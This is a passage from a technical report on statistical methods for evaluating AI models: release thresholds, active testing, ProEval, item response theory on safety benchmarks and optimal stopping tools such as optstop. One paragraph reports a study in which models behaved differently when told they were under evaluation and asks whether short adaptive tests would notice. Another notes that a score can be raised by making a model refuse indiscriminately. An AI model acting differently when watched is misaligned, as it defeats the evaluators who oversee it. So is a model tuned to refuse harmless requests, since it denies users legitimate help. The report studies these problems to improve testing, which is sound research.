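In the release example, this limit is 4.8%. A developer who accepts up to a 1% chance of danger behaves as if a dangerous release were 99 times as bad as a safe one is good. This ratio can't be worked out from a rule based on test results alone, because the chance of danger after a pass also depends on the prior. In the release example, releasing every model that passes would mean accepting a 2.4% chance of danger at one prior and 5.3% at another.

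Another option is to limit the probability of serious harm. The developer rules out every action that has more than, say, a 1% chance of causing damage above a fixed amount, then chooses the most useful remaining action. Murray and colleagues suggest that some decision-makers may prefer a probability like this to an average. The developer then doesn't have to decide how much profit would offset a catastrophe, but somebody still has to choose the amount and the percentage.

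Whether a release is acceptable can depend on how harm is measured. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* mentions two measures from finance. *Value at risk* is the loss that an action stays at or below with a given probability, and *conditional value at risk* is the average loss in the remaining, worst cases. Suppose a release has a 96% chance of causing $1 million of damage and a 4% chance of causing $100 million. The expected damage is about $5 million. The value at risk at 95% is $1 million, because the larger loss has a probability below 5%. The conditional value at risk, averaged over the worst 5% of cases, is about $80 million. A $10 million limit would therefore allow the release if it applied to expected damage or value at risk, but not if it applied to conditional value at risk.

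A regulator would also have to choose how much confidence to require in the estimate. If it capped the expected annual loss in the ransomware scenario at $1 billion, the most likely value of $103 million would be far below the cap. But the estimate would fail if the regulator also required 95% confidence, because its range extends to $1.7 billion.

### Whether a test justifies its burden

Regulators face a related question when they decide which tests to demand. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* addresses it for the European Union, where the law requires public measures to be suitable, necessary and balanced. A test is *suitable* if it provides a minimum of information about the risk. How much it provides depends on whether the test is realistic, sensitive to differences between models, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. A test is *necessary*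 if no test with a lighter burden is at least as informative. It is *balanced* if its burden does not clearly outweigh the information it provides. The burden includes money, computing power, staff time and intrusion into the developer's systems.

The paper applies this to three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval is cheap and points the model towards the flawed code, so failure is informative but success proves little. BountyBench is more realistic but takes more work to set up. CyberGym appears to cost the most, but it covers the most flaws, so its results are statistically stronger. A regulator might start with HonestCyberEval and require the others only if the results or other signs point to a higher risk. The paper proposes that evaluators continue testing until they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk, and notes that the precautionary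 principle in EU law gives this aim considerable weight.

This resembles the conditional testing plans of decision theory, but the stopping points can differ. Once no later result could justify a release, further testing may increase confidence in the estimate but cannot change the decision. Without a statement of the losses, a regulator cannot tell when testing has reached that point.

According to the paper, no single number can capture how informative a test is. One test may reveal more than another about one aspect of a risk but less about a different aspect, so choosing between the tests takes a value judgement informed by science. The value of information is a single number, but it can be calculated only after someone has specified the losses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns against adopting simplified risk scores too early. An invented loss of 200 could make a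 decision that the developer had already made look better justified than it is.

The reply is that other people can examine a stated loss. Murray and colleagues make this case for publishing numbers in general, because experts can then see exactly where they disagree. The release example shows how useful this can be. Suppose two members of a committee put the loss from a dangerous release at 50 and 300, and agree on everything else:

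| | Loss of 50 | Loss of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision without a test | Release | Hold back |
| Decision after a pass | Release | Release |
| Decision after a flag | Hold back | Hold back |
| Value of the test | 3.1 | 2.1 |

Before the test, the two members disagree about what to do. The test is worth 2.1 to each of them, and they will agree on the decision whatever the result, even though they still disagree about how bad a dangerous release would be. A third member who puts that loss at 500 would hold the model back even after a pass. This member disagrees with the others about the size of the loss, and repeating the test to get a more precise score would be a poor way to resolve that.

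## Estimating an average score from fewer test items

The third premise, that a surrogate can predict the results of runs nobody has made, has its best chance on tests made up of many short questions. Earlier models have often answered the same questions, so there is plenty of data to fit. The evaluator also wants only one number, the average over all N items:

S = (1/N) · Σ_j z_j

Here z_j is 1 if the model fails item *j* and 0 if it passes.

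The obvious way to save money is to run a random sample of the items. If a model fails 10% of a large test, an estimate of that rate from 100 random items has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and an estimate from 400 has one of 1.5. The squared error is inversely proportional to the number of items, so a method that halves it is as accurate as a random sample twice the size. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on shortening tests and cites evidence that fewer than 20% of the items in several popular tests give nearly the same results as the full set. A random sample can often do that too, so a surrogate is worth the trouble only if it is more accurate than a random sample of the same size.

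### Active testing

*Active testing* estimates a model's average performance from chosen items instead of random ones. Suppose a test has ten items, and the model's loss, which measures how bad an answer is, equals 4 on two of them and 0.5 on the other eight, for an average of 1.2. An evaluator who can check only one random item gets either 4 or 0.5.

If a surrogate has predicted the losses correctly, the evaluator can draw items with probabilities proportional to those losses, which are 1/3 for each hard item and 1/24 for each easy one. Hard items now come up two thirds of the time, and the evaluator has to correct for this by dividing each loss by 10 times the item's probability. A hard item then gives 4/(10 × 1/3) = 1.2 and an easy one gives 0.5/(10 × 1/24) = 1.2, so every possible draw gives the right answer.

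For several draws without repeats, the weights are slightly more complicated. Let M be the number of draws, ℓ_m the loss on the *m*th item drawn, and q_m the probability with which the evaluator drew it. The estimate is

Ŝ = (1/M) · Σ_m v_m · ℓ_m

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [1/((N − m + 1) · q_m) − 1]

If every remaining item is equally likely to be selected at each draw, all the weights are 1 and the formula is a plain average. The estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the surrogate is, as long as every remaining item has some chance of being selected.

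An unbiased estimate can still be unreliable. Suppose the surrogate misclassifies one of the two hard items as easy. The evaluator then has only a 1 in 17 chance of drawing that item, which gives an estimate of 6.8, while any other draw gives 0.85. The long-run average is still 1.2, but an evaluator who tests once will probably underestimate the loss. The variance is 1.96, the same as for one random item, so this single error removes the whole benefit of using the surrogate.

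In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews and recognising hate speech. The labels, which are correct answers that people have to supply, were the main expense. Their surrogate was another language model, which they never retrained but gave a few labelled examples in its prompt. They favoured items on which the surrogate and the tested model disagreed.

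The median reduction in squared error, compared with choosing items at random, was 32% across all combinations of task, model and budget up to 400 labels. Random selection would need about 1.5 times as many labels (1/0.68) to match that error. The largest reduction was 80%, which random selection would need five times as many labels to match. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even for a model ten times larger.

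An evaluator of a frontier model often already has the correct answers and wants to run the model on fewer items. Berrada and colleagues also tested this case, using only the surrogate's predictions to choose the items. Their method beat random selection on three of four datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth.

The method failed when the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 served as the surrogate for testing itself on the film reviews. Of the 136 reviews on which the model had the highest loss, 67% had an incorrect label, and removing all 136 fixed the problem. The method probably failed because, as in the ten-item example, the surrogate and the tested model agreed confidently, so the evaluator rarely drew these reviews, and each one it did draw had a large loss and a large weight. This problem did not occur with the smaller surrogate.

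A user who tests only once can't tell how far off the estimate is, so Berrada and colleagues estimate the error by resampling the weighted losses. With at least 100 labels, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true squared error about 94% of the time. With fewer labels, the error estimates were poor, although users running short tests would need them most.

### ProEval and other models' scores

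Google DeepMind's ProEval, which Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, introduced in April 2026, relies much more heavily on its surrogate. It is a Gaussian process whose prior comes from other models' results on the same items. If y_ij is 1 when earlier model *i* failed item *j*, and there are K earlier models, the prior mean and covariance are

μ_j = (1/K) · Σ_i y_ij

k_jl = 1/(K − 1) · Σ_i (y_ij − μ_j)(y_il − μ_l)

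Suppose 30% of earlier models failed item A, 30% failed item B, and 24% failed both. Each item has a prior failure rate of 0.3 and a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and their covariance is 0.24 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.15. The new model then fails item A. With no noise in the result, the prediction for item B becomes

0.3 + (0.15/0.21) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.8

This matches a direct count, since 24 of every 30 models that failed A also failed B. If the new model had passed A, the prediction for B would have fallen to 0.09.

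*Bayesian quadrature* turns these predictions into an estimate of the average, along with its uncertainty:

E[S] = (1/N) · Σ_j μ_j

Var[S] = (1/N²) · Σ_j Σ_l k_jl

Both formulas use the updated means and covariances. For the two items, the estimated failure rate rises from 0.3 to 0.9 after the failure on A, and the variance falls from 0.18 to 0.026. ProEval tests the item that will reduce this variance most. If a third item C had the same variance but no correlation with the others, testing A would reduce the variance of the average nearly three times as much as testing C. The reduction does not depend on the model's answers, so the evaluator can choose a batch in advance and run it in parallel.

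Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested ProEval on 16 models and nine datasets. On four datasets, it estimated Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score to within one percentage point, often after only one or two items. Competing methods needed 8 to 65 times as many items. With so few answers from Gemini itself, the accuracy must come mainly from the other models' results. These counts also understate how many items a real user would need, because counting stops as soon as the error reaches one point, and a user would not know when that had happened.

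The same experiments help to separate the contribution of the surrogate from that of choosing the items. These are the errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percentage points, after running 1% of each dataset:

| Dataset | Random items, plain average | Random items with surrogate | Chosen items with surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| MMLU, professional law | 6.3 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
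| StrategyQA, implicit reasoning | 6.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| ToxicChat, toxic messages | 6.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| DICES, unsafe conversations | 10.0 | 6.4 | 6.7 |

Choosing which items to test made a large difference on the law questions, but on the last three datasets nearly all the improvement came from the surrogate. A failure on ToxicChat or DICES means the model disagreed with people about whether a text was safe, so neither dataset measures whether the model itself would do harm.

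ProEval can work on a new test that no model has taken by treating questions with similar text as related, but this was less reliable. On DICES, the error was about 0.25, compared with 0.10 for random sampling. One version of the method still beat random sampling on six of the nine datasets, but an evaluator with a new test would not know beforehand whether it would do so on theirs.

Earlier scores can also mislead if they come from badly matched models; combining such models raised the error by up to 100 times. ProEval therefore groups models by their behaviour on other tests, uses only those in the same group as the new model, and gives no estimate if there are fewer than three. Huang, Zeng and colleagues also prove a limit on the error, but roughly speaking it is informative only if earlier models greatly outnumber test items. A developer with thousands of training checkpoints may meet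 that condition, but an evaluator with 16 models does not.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a new model's benchmark scores from those of older models. It found that a few scores from the new model helped more than additional scores from older models, so a developer who already has some older scores may have better uses for its money than collecting more of them.

ProEval has a second mode that searches for failures instead of estimating an average score. It selects items that the surrogate predicts are likely to fail, preferring those with the most uncertain predictions. With 100 items from existing datasets, 48% of the selected items were failures on StrategyQA and 30% on GSM8K, compared with 17% and 7% of random items. ProEval can also give likely failures to another language model as examples for writing new questions. With GPT-5 as the tested model, 19% of these new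 StrategyQA-style questions caused failures, compared with 5% of questions written without guidance. These percentages don't measure how common failures are in normal use, because the method searches for failures. For a safety evaluator, finding failures may be more valuable than estimating the average, since even one example can reveal a flaw in a safeguard.

### Using history without trusting it

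*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) introduces Factorized Active Querying, which also learns from earlier models but corrects for the surrogate's mistakes. The surrogate describes each model by a short list of abilities *u* and each question by a list *v* of the abilities it requires. Its predicted probability of a correct answer is σ(u·v), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The question lists come from past results and stay fixed. After each answer, the method updates its estimate of the new model's abilities and draws another question.

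If p̂_j is the predicted chance of a correct answer to question *j*, each draw gives the estimate

φ = (1/N) · Σ_j p̂_j + (z − p̂)/(N · q)

Here *z* is 1 if the answer to the drawn question is correct, p̂ is the prediction for that question, and *q* is the probability of drawing it. Suppose the surrogate predicts an average accuracy of 70%, but 60% for one question that the evaluator draws at twice the normal rate. A wrong answer to that question gives 0.7 − 0.6/2 = 0.4, and a correct one gives 0.7 + 0.4/2 = 0.9. The final estimate is the average of these numbers over all draws. If the surrogate is too optimistic, wrong answers come up more often than predicted and pull the average down. Mistakes in the surrogate therefore make the estimate less precise without biasing it.

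Wu and colleagues used results from about 4,400 models on a public leaderboard. They treated the older half as history and tested the method on the newer half, using one set of 12,000 questions and another of 9,500. With complete history, the method did as well as random sampling with four to five times as many questions. This equivalent number of random questions was 1.8 to 2.4 times that of the best alternative. The method's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, with no systematic difference between older and newer models. With only 0.1% of the historical answers available, its advantage was small, and the best alternative did slightly better at the two largest question budgets.

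The method probably performs better on the leaderboard than it would on a new frontier model. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* that most of the thousands of models on the leaderboard are adaptations of a small number of base models. A new adaptation is much easier to predict than a model from a new training run. For a model from a new training run, the correction would keep the interval valid, but the method would probably save fewer test items.

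### Adaptive safety tests

*Item response theory* is a statistical model that estimates test-takers' abilities and items' difficulties together. Test designers developed it for people, and it is behind adaptive exams that give harder questions to stronger candidates. In its most common form for language models, the chance that a model with ability θ passes an item is

P = σ(a · (θ − b))

The difficulty *b* is the ability θ at which a model has a 50% chance of passing the item. The discrimination *a* is how sharply that chance rises around that point. On a safety test, passing usually means refusing a harmful request, so a higher θ describes a model that refuses more reliably.

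An item's *Fisher information* measures how much an answer to it tells the evaluator about ability:

I = a² · P · (1 − P)

The standard error of θ is about one divided by the square root of the total information. For a model with an ability of 0, an item with discrimination a = 2 and difficulty b = 0 has an information of 1. If the difficulty were 3, the model would almost certainly fail, and the information would be 0.01. If the difficulty were 0 but the discrimination were 0.5, the information would be 0.06. One well-chosen item can therefore provide as much information as 16 or even 100 poorly chosen ones. An adaptive test repeatedly picks the item with the most information at the current ability estimate, runs it and updates the estimate.

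Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied item response theory to six safety tests. They fitted the item parameters using some models, then tried to reproduce the full test's ranking of ten others. They measured agreement by the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, and looked for the shortest test that reached 0.90.

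| Safety test | Items in full test | Adaptive items needed | Agreement from as many random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP, biology | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | more than 3,000 | 0.97 |

Wherever the adaptive test reached 0.90, it cut the number of items by at least 80%, and by 99.9% on AIR-Bench. On HarmBench, random selection did just as well. On SafetyBench, the adaptive test had not reached 0.90 after 3,000 items, while random selection needed about 556.

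AIR-Bench shows how much of such a saving is due to the size of the original test. Random selection reached 0.93 agreement with 38 items, also a cut of more than 99%. At most, the adaptive test reduced those 38 items to six, and random selection had essentially caught up by about 50 items. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that only a few AIR-Bench items separate models sharply, and that an adaptive test uses these first and then has to continue with ordinary ones. They found that adaptive selection generally helps more when items vary widely in how sharply they separate models, though HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests did not fit this pattern well.

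Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety tests and measured the error in the score as well as the ranking. On three of the tests, about ten adaptive items were enough to cut the cost by 97% to 99%. The error from these items was 18% to 34% lower than from ten random items, which would have cost about the same. In terms of squared error, ten adaptive items were worth roughly 15 to 23 random ones. At 50 items, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight tests.

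Their results also give a reason not to combine everything into one safety score. Three separate abilities explained 77% of the variation between models: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context. Models that did well on tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. If most of the tests in an average measure refusal, a developer could raise the average by making a model refuse indiscriminately.

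All these methods need initial data before they can reduce the amount needed for later evaluations. The AIR-Bench study used 82 models' answers to 5,694 items, about 467,000 answers in total. Spagliardi and colleagues therefore recommend the approach for tests that evaluators will use repeatedly, and suggest running the full test if it is short or needed only once.

### Counting tokens instead of items

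Ten long items can cost more than a hundred short ones. Krumdick and colleagues found that an average question about faulty tables cost 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as one about world religions. They collected 65 models' answers to 109,564 items from 163 tasks, and used a few items from some tasks to predict a new model's scores on 112 other tasks. Their version of item response theory gives each model several abilities, one of which affects its answers to every item. They choose the items expected to most reduce the uncertainty of the predicted scores.

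After only 16 items, the average error on the 112 unseen tasks was below seven percentage points. Krumdick and colleagues then divided each item's selection score by its expected number of tokens, which cut the total needed to reach that error from 141,000 tokens to 22,000, or by about 85%. By this measure, four 100-token items with an information of 0.25 each are a better choice than one 6,000-token item with an information of 1. Choosing the items with the fewest expected tokens, regardless of information, did not work.

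Random selection needed almost 400,000 tokens for the same error. Choosing informative items reduced the number of tokens by a factor of nearly three, and accounting for answer length reduced it by another factor of six. The second step is easy to copy because it requires only a record of past answer lengths. But the main analysis left out reasoning models, whose token use per item varies with their effort setting, and nearly all frontier models now reason at length. An average error of seven points would also be too large for many purposes, since a model that fails 3% of a safety test is very different from one that fails 10%.

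### Why the savings differ so much

Expressed as a saving over random selection, the results are closer together and mostly smaller than the headlines:

| Method and task | Saving over random items |
|---|---|
| Active testing, text classification | about 1.5 times, at best 5 |
| ProEval, four datasets with earlier scores | 8 to 65 times |
| Factorized Active Querying, complete history | 4 to 5 times |
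| Adaptive items, scores on three safety tests | about 1.5 to 2.3 times |
| Adaptive items, rankings on four safety tests | at most 3 to 6 times |
| Cost-aware items, 112 unseen tasks | about 18 times, in tokens |

The fifth row leaves out HarmBench and SafetyBench, where adaptive selection had no advantage in reaching 0.90. Its upper limits come from the longest random test that Spagliardi and colleagues still found slightly worse than an adaptive test of the same length.

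Reported reductions of 97% or 99% in the number of test items compare a short test with the full one. The error of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of a much larger test, so even random sampling can give a large percentage reduction if the full test is huge. A developer who already uses a random sample would get a much smaller reduction by switching to one of these methods.

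The rest of the variation depends largely on how much data from earlier models the surrogate starts with. Active testing used none and had the smallest median saving. Factorized Active Querying had millions of historical answers, and its advantage almost disappeared without them. ProEval saved the most because other models' scores determined much of its estimate, but it also had the worst failures. According to Ling and colleagues, historical data can become less useful when a new model differs greatly from earlier ones, for instance by being much more capable. Evaluators of frontier models face this problem with every major release.

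Surrogates help most when an evaluator can run only 10 or 20 items. With more items, several studies found random selection hard to beat. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that it sometimes beat adaptive rules that had access to historical data. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) reports that BestRand, a method built on random subsets, did best when only a few earlier models were available and remained competitive with hundreds or thousands. However, *HoloCosm* (2026) found that random subsets can be accurate on average even though individual subsets vary substantially in quality, so a developer who plans to reuse one for years should first check it against past results.

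### From a ranking to a release decision

Rank correlation can stay high despite errors that would matter in a release decision. In a ranking of ten models, swapping first with second, third with fourth, and so on puts every model in the wrong place, but the correlation with the original ranking is still 0.94. If instead the least safe model moved up three places, the correlation would be 0.93. Both rankings would meet the 0.90 standard in the safety study.

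*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measured how often short tests put two models in the right order, and called a test consistent if it did so at least 80% of the time. With ten items, no method of choosing items could consistently order models that were 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a large test of knowledge and reasoning. For models two points apart, ten items gave the right order at most 65% of the time. Ordering similar models consistently often took 250 items, and at that size, random selection was competitive with the other methods. Successive versions of a model often have scores this close, so a short test could easily miss a small decline in safety.

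A release decision usually depends on a threshold, and the number of test items needed depends on how close the model's true failure rate is to it. Suppose a developer will not release a model that fails more than 5% of a safety test. If a model's true failure rate is 20%, it takes about 28 random items to put the threshold two standard errors from that rate. If the true rate is 4%, it takes about 1,540. A method that needs a fifth as many items would reduce this to about 310, still far more than the ten items in the most striking results. A test that can stop early would save the most items on the first model and very few on the second.

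An accurate average can also hide the most important failures. Suppose 20 of a test's 1,000 items ask for help with weapons, and the model gives dangerous help on five of them. Those five failures raise its overall failure rate by only half a percentage point, less than the one-point error that counts as success for ProEval. The developer could estimate the failure rate on the weapons items separately or give them more weight, but the surrogate would then have much less data to learn from.

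Methods that learn from past models tend to ignore items that all of those models passed. In ProEval's prior, such an item has zero variance and zero covariance with every other item. The surrogate therefore predicts with certainty that the new model will pass it too, so testing it appears to add no information. Both studies of item response theory removed items on which all models gave the same result, because those items do not help to rank the models. But if a new model were the first to explain how to make a nerve agent, the failure would be on an item that every earlier model had passed. Factorized Active Querying gives every question some chance of being selected, so it could find the failure, but only by luck.

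Short adaptive tests may also make dishonest behaviour harder to notice. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models in a prompt that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, sometimes on every item and sometimes only on some. They then checked the answers to 196 items for improbable patterns, such as failing easy items but passing hard ones. This caught 90% or more of the cases in which the model changed its behaviour on only some items, but only 35% of those in which it did so on every item. It also falsely flagged 10% of normal models. An adaptive test picks items that the model is about equally likely to pass or fail, so no single answer is surprising. To run the same check, an evaluator would have to add items that look uninformative.

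A short test can at best reproduce the full test's score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues stress that matching this score does not show that the full test predicts safety after release.

Frequent monitoring is a better use for these methods. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest short tests for training checkpoints, changes to the system prompt and minor updates, when a developer could not afford to run the full test each time. The developer can compare each version with the last, using the same items and a large history of closely related models. If a short test raises an alarm, the developer can run the full test to check whether the alarm is false before doing anything else.

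## Stopping when the answer is clear enough

The number of runs needed depends on the failure rate, which the evaluator does not yet know, so a number fixed in advance is likely to be too large or too small. With a *stopping rule*, the evaluator uses the results so far to decide whether to make another run.

### Clearing a model at a 5% limit

Take again the developer who will not release a model that fails more than 5% of the time. Assume that each run fails independently with the same probability θ, and start from a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally probable. After *r* failures and *s* clean runs, the posterior is proportional to

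θ^r · (1 − θ)^s

If there were no failures,

P(θ > 0.05) = 0.95^(s + 1)

This probability is 5.1% after 57 clean runs and 4.8% after 58, so a developer who accepts a 5% chance of being wrong can stop at 58. One failure raises the number of runs needed to 92, two raise it to 123 and three raise it to 152.

Rejecting a bad model takes far fewer runs. After 4 failures in 10 runs, the probability that the failure rate is below 5% is about 0.011%. The model could still pass if the next 170 runs had no failures, but the posterior probability of that is about 1 in 3 million, so testing can stop immediately.

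A different prior changes these numbers. We can describe each alternative by the imaginary runs it adds to the uniform prior:

| Prior | Chance of a rate below 5% before testing | Clean runs needed to clear | Chance of a rate below 5% after 4 failures in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5% | 58 | 0.011% |
| Uniform plus 18 clean runs | 62% | 40 | 1.4% |
| Uniform plus one failure and one clean run | 0.7% | 90 | 0.002% |

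The uniform prior assigns a 95% probability to the model being over the limit before any testing, so it is less neutral than it sounds. Under all three priors, the model fails after 4 failures in 10 runs. The number of clean runs needed to pass varies much more between priors, so a developer could shorten the test considerably by choosing a favourable one.

The disagreement can be even larger when the limit is very low, as it is for safety-critical software. In an example from *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), a standard prior requires 4,602 runs without failure, while a deliberately conservative method requires about 47,000 to 52,000.

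The same paper discusses what to do when engineers repair a fault during a test. It cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that restarting the count is less cautious than keeping the earlier results and assuming the repair changed nothing. In our example, if the tenth run fails, the developer needs 82 more clean runs if it keeps the earlier results and 58 if it restarts. With a uniform prior, however, restarting requires more runs if the failure comes after run 34, so a cautious evaluator would require whichever number is larger.

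The assumption that runs are independent can matter as much as the prior. Suppose the evaluator gets 60 clean runs by repeating six prompts ten times each. If a prompt always gives the same result, there are only six independent results, and the chance that the rate exceeds 5% is still 70%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that assuming independence can make such assessments extremely optimistic.

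### How optstop works

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, released a tool called optstop in August 2026. It works with Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations, and it treats repeats of an item differently from new items. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes the method. For pass-or-fail scores, its model of a task is

θ_i = σ(μ + τ · z_i)

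successes on item *i* ~ Binomial(n_i, θ_i)

Here θ_i is the chance of success on item *i*, n_i is the number of times the AI model has tried it, and σ again turns any number into a probability. μ is the task's general level, τ is the spread between items, and z_i is the item's own deviation, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The prior for μ is a normal distribution centred on a 50% success rate, and the prior for τ is exponential. The statistical model is *hierarchical*, so it estimates the items and the task together. An item's estimate is close to the task's average after two runs and mostly reflects the item's own results after ten.

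The tool then works as follows:

1. Run the items in random order, and stop repeating an item once its own estimate is precise enough.
2. At regular intervals, refit the model and compute a 97% *credible interval* for the average score, a range that contains it with 97% posterior probability.
3. Stop the task if the interval is narrower than a chosen width, by default 5 percentage points.
4. Otherwise, fit a line to the recent widths, and stop if they have almost ceased to shrink.
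5. If neither rule applies, continue to the end of the planned budget.

Early stopping could miss a dangerous ability that the model shows only rarely, so when the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. In a simulation with a true success rate of 0.65%, this safeguard increased the number of runs before stopping from 120 to 910 and lowered the estimate from 2.7% to 0.8%.

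optstop's safeguard applies only to scores near zero. If a test awards a point for each safe reply, a model that rarely does harm scores close to 100%, so the safeguard does not apply. An evaluator looking for rare harmful replies should award points for harmful replies instead.

The method also assumes that the order of the results carries no information. If the easy items come first, the early average will be too high, and optstop may stop before it reaches the hard ones. Inspect can shuffle the items but does not by default. The assumption also fails if the developer updates the model during the test, or if the evaluator picks each item based on earlier answers. An evaluator therefore cannot simply add optstop to the adaptive tests that choose the most informative items.

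### What optstop saved

Pilditch tested optstop on three kinds of score at three levels of performance, and planned ten repeats of about 200 items for each of the nine settings. The models completed every run so that Pilditch could compare the result from stopping early with the full result.

| Kind of score | Planned runs saved | Average difference from the full result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 59% to 84% | 0.6 points |
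| Rating from 0 to 10 | 57% to 92% | 0.1 points |
| Continuous | 93% to 97% | 1.1 points |

The largest difference was 2.2 points on a 100-point scale. For ratings, optstop tracks the most common score, which may not reflect occasional terrible replies.

These savings depend on how wasteful the original plan was. With five repeats of 100 items on each of three tasks, optstop saved about 60%. AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges that leaner tests may save less, but adds that cutting even a few runs is worthwhile when each is long and expensive. Pilditch also computed plain averages from random samples the same size as the shortened tests, and on pass-or-fail scores these were at most 1.7 points from the full result. The tool is therefore mainly useful for finding a suitable sample size during the test, since a plain average of that many runs is about as accurate.

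In simulations with pass-or-fail scores, optstop's nominal 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time, and never when that rate was exactly 0% or 100%. Pilditch stresses that optstop guarantees that an interval is narrow but not that it is accurate. An interval that ends just below a 5% limit is therefore weaker evidence for release than it appears.

### The dispute over repeated looks

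Pilditch justifies checking the results repeatedly by the *stopping rule principle*, which follows from Bayes' rule. If the evaluator stops after *r* failures and *s* clean runs, then

p(θ | data, stopped) ∝ p(θ) · θ^r · (1 − θ)^s · P(stop | data)

The last factor depends on the data but not on the failure rate θ, so it cancels out of the posterior. The posterior after 58 clean runs is therefore the same whether the evaluator planned 58 runs or checked after each run and stopped at 58. *Safe Testing* (2019) traces this result to Barnard in 1947.

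The principle has exceptions. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) explains that a stopping rule can be informative. If an engineer ends a test early after seeing alarming internal logs, the decision to stop is evidence about the model, and the last factor no longer cancels. Pilditch also concedes that the principle does not strictly cover optstop's estimates for single items, because their prior depends on the data.

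Frequentist statisticians judge a procedure by how often it would go wrong if people used it many times. Suppose a model's true failure rate is just above 5%, and the evaluator checks after every run, using the uniform prior and clearing the model as soon as the posterior allows. The chance of a false clearance grows with the length of the test:

| Runs allowed | Chance of having cleared the model |
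|---|---|
| 58 | 5.1% |
| 92 | 7.8% |
| 123 | 9.7% |
| 152 | 11.0% |

A failure in the first 58 runs only gives the model another chance to pass later. The same problem affects *p-values*, which measure how surprising the data would be if a hypothesis were true. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who keeps checking a p-value is certain to eventually reject a true hypothesis. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) calls it cheating to stop at will when using p-values.

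Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The Bayesian calculation gives the share of cleared models that are over the limit, which stays below 5% however often the evaluator looks, provided the models really come from the prior. The frequentist calculation gives the share of models just over the limit that get cleared, which is 11% by run 152. *Safe Testing* notes that the purely Bayesian approach relies on adequate beliefs. The uniform prior would be a poor description of the models if a developer kept submitting borderline ones and decided when each test ended. A regulator therefore has good reason to use the frequentist calculation as well.

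### Tests that allow constant checking

An *anytime-valid* test limits false clearances no matter when the evaluator stops. One way to build such a test is to bet against the claim that the failure rate is 5% or more. The evaluator starts with 1 unit of imaginary money, multiplies it by 0.99/0.95 after each clean run, and multiplies it by 0.01/0.05 after each failure. If the true rate is 5%, the expected multiplier is

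0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 1

and it is lower for higher rates, so the evaluator cannot expect to gain if the claim is true. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) calls such a running total an *e-process*. By a theorem known as Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20 if the claim is true. The evaluator can therefore check after every run and clear the model once the total reaches 20.

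This takes 73 runs if all are clean and 113 if one fails, compared with 58 and 92 for the posterior rule. The extra runs are needed because the evaluator is allowed to look at the results at any time. An evaluator who bet everything on clean runs would need only 59, but a single failure would permanently reduce the total to zero.

The running total is also a *Bayes factor*, the ratio of the data's probability under two hypotheses, here rates of 1% and 5%. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) proves that, under certain conditions, a Bayes factor with this kind of threshold keeps its error rate under any stopping rule. A Bayesian and a frequentist could therefore use the same test. However, *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) cautions that controlling false alarms is a frequentist guarantee, and only some Bayesian procedures provide it.

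Adding a second threshold, at which the evaluator gives up, turns the method into Wald's sequential test from the 1940s. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies this test to agents to tell a 90% success rate from an 80% one. A test with a fixed number of runs needs about 109. *AgentAssay* reports that the sequential test needs an average of 52 if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse. Wald's usual approximation gives about 54 in both cases, so a reduction of around half is the safer estimate.

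If the evaluator plans only a few checks, making each one stricter is enough. With five planned checks, a common correction lowers the permitted error at each from 5% to about 1.6%. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied this correction to results from 206 models that process images and text. Stopping when the score was known to within 2.5 points saved 80% of the evaluation cost.

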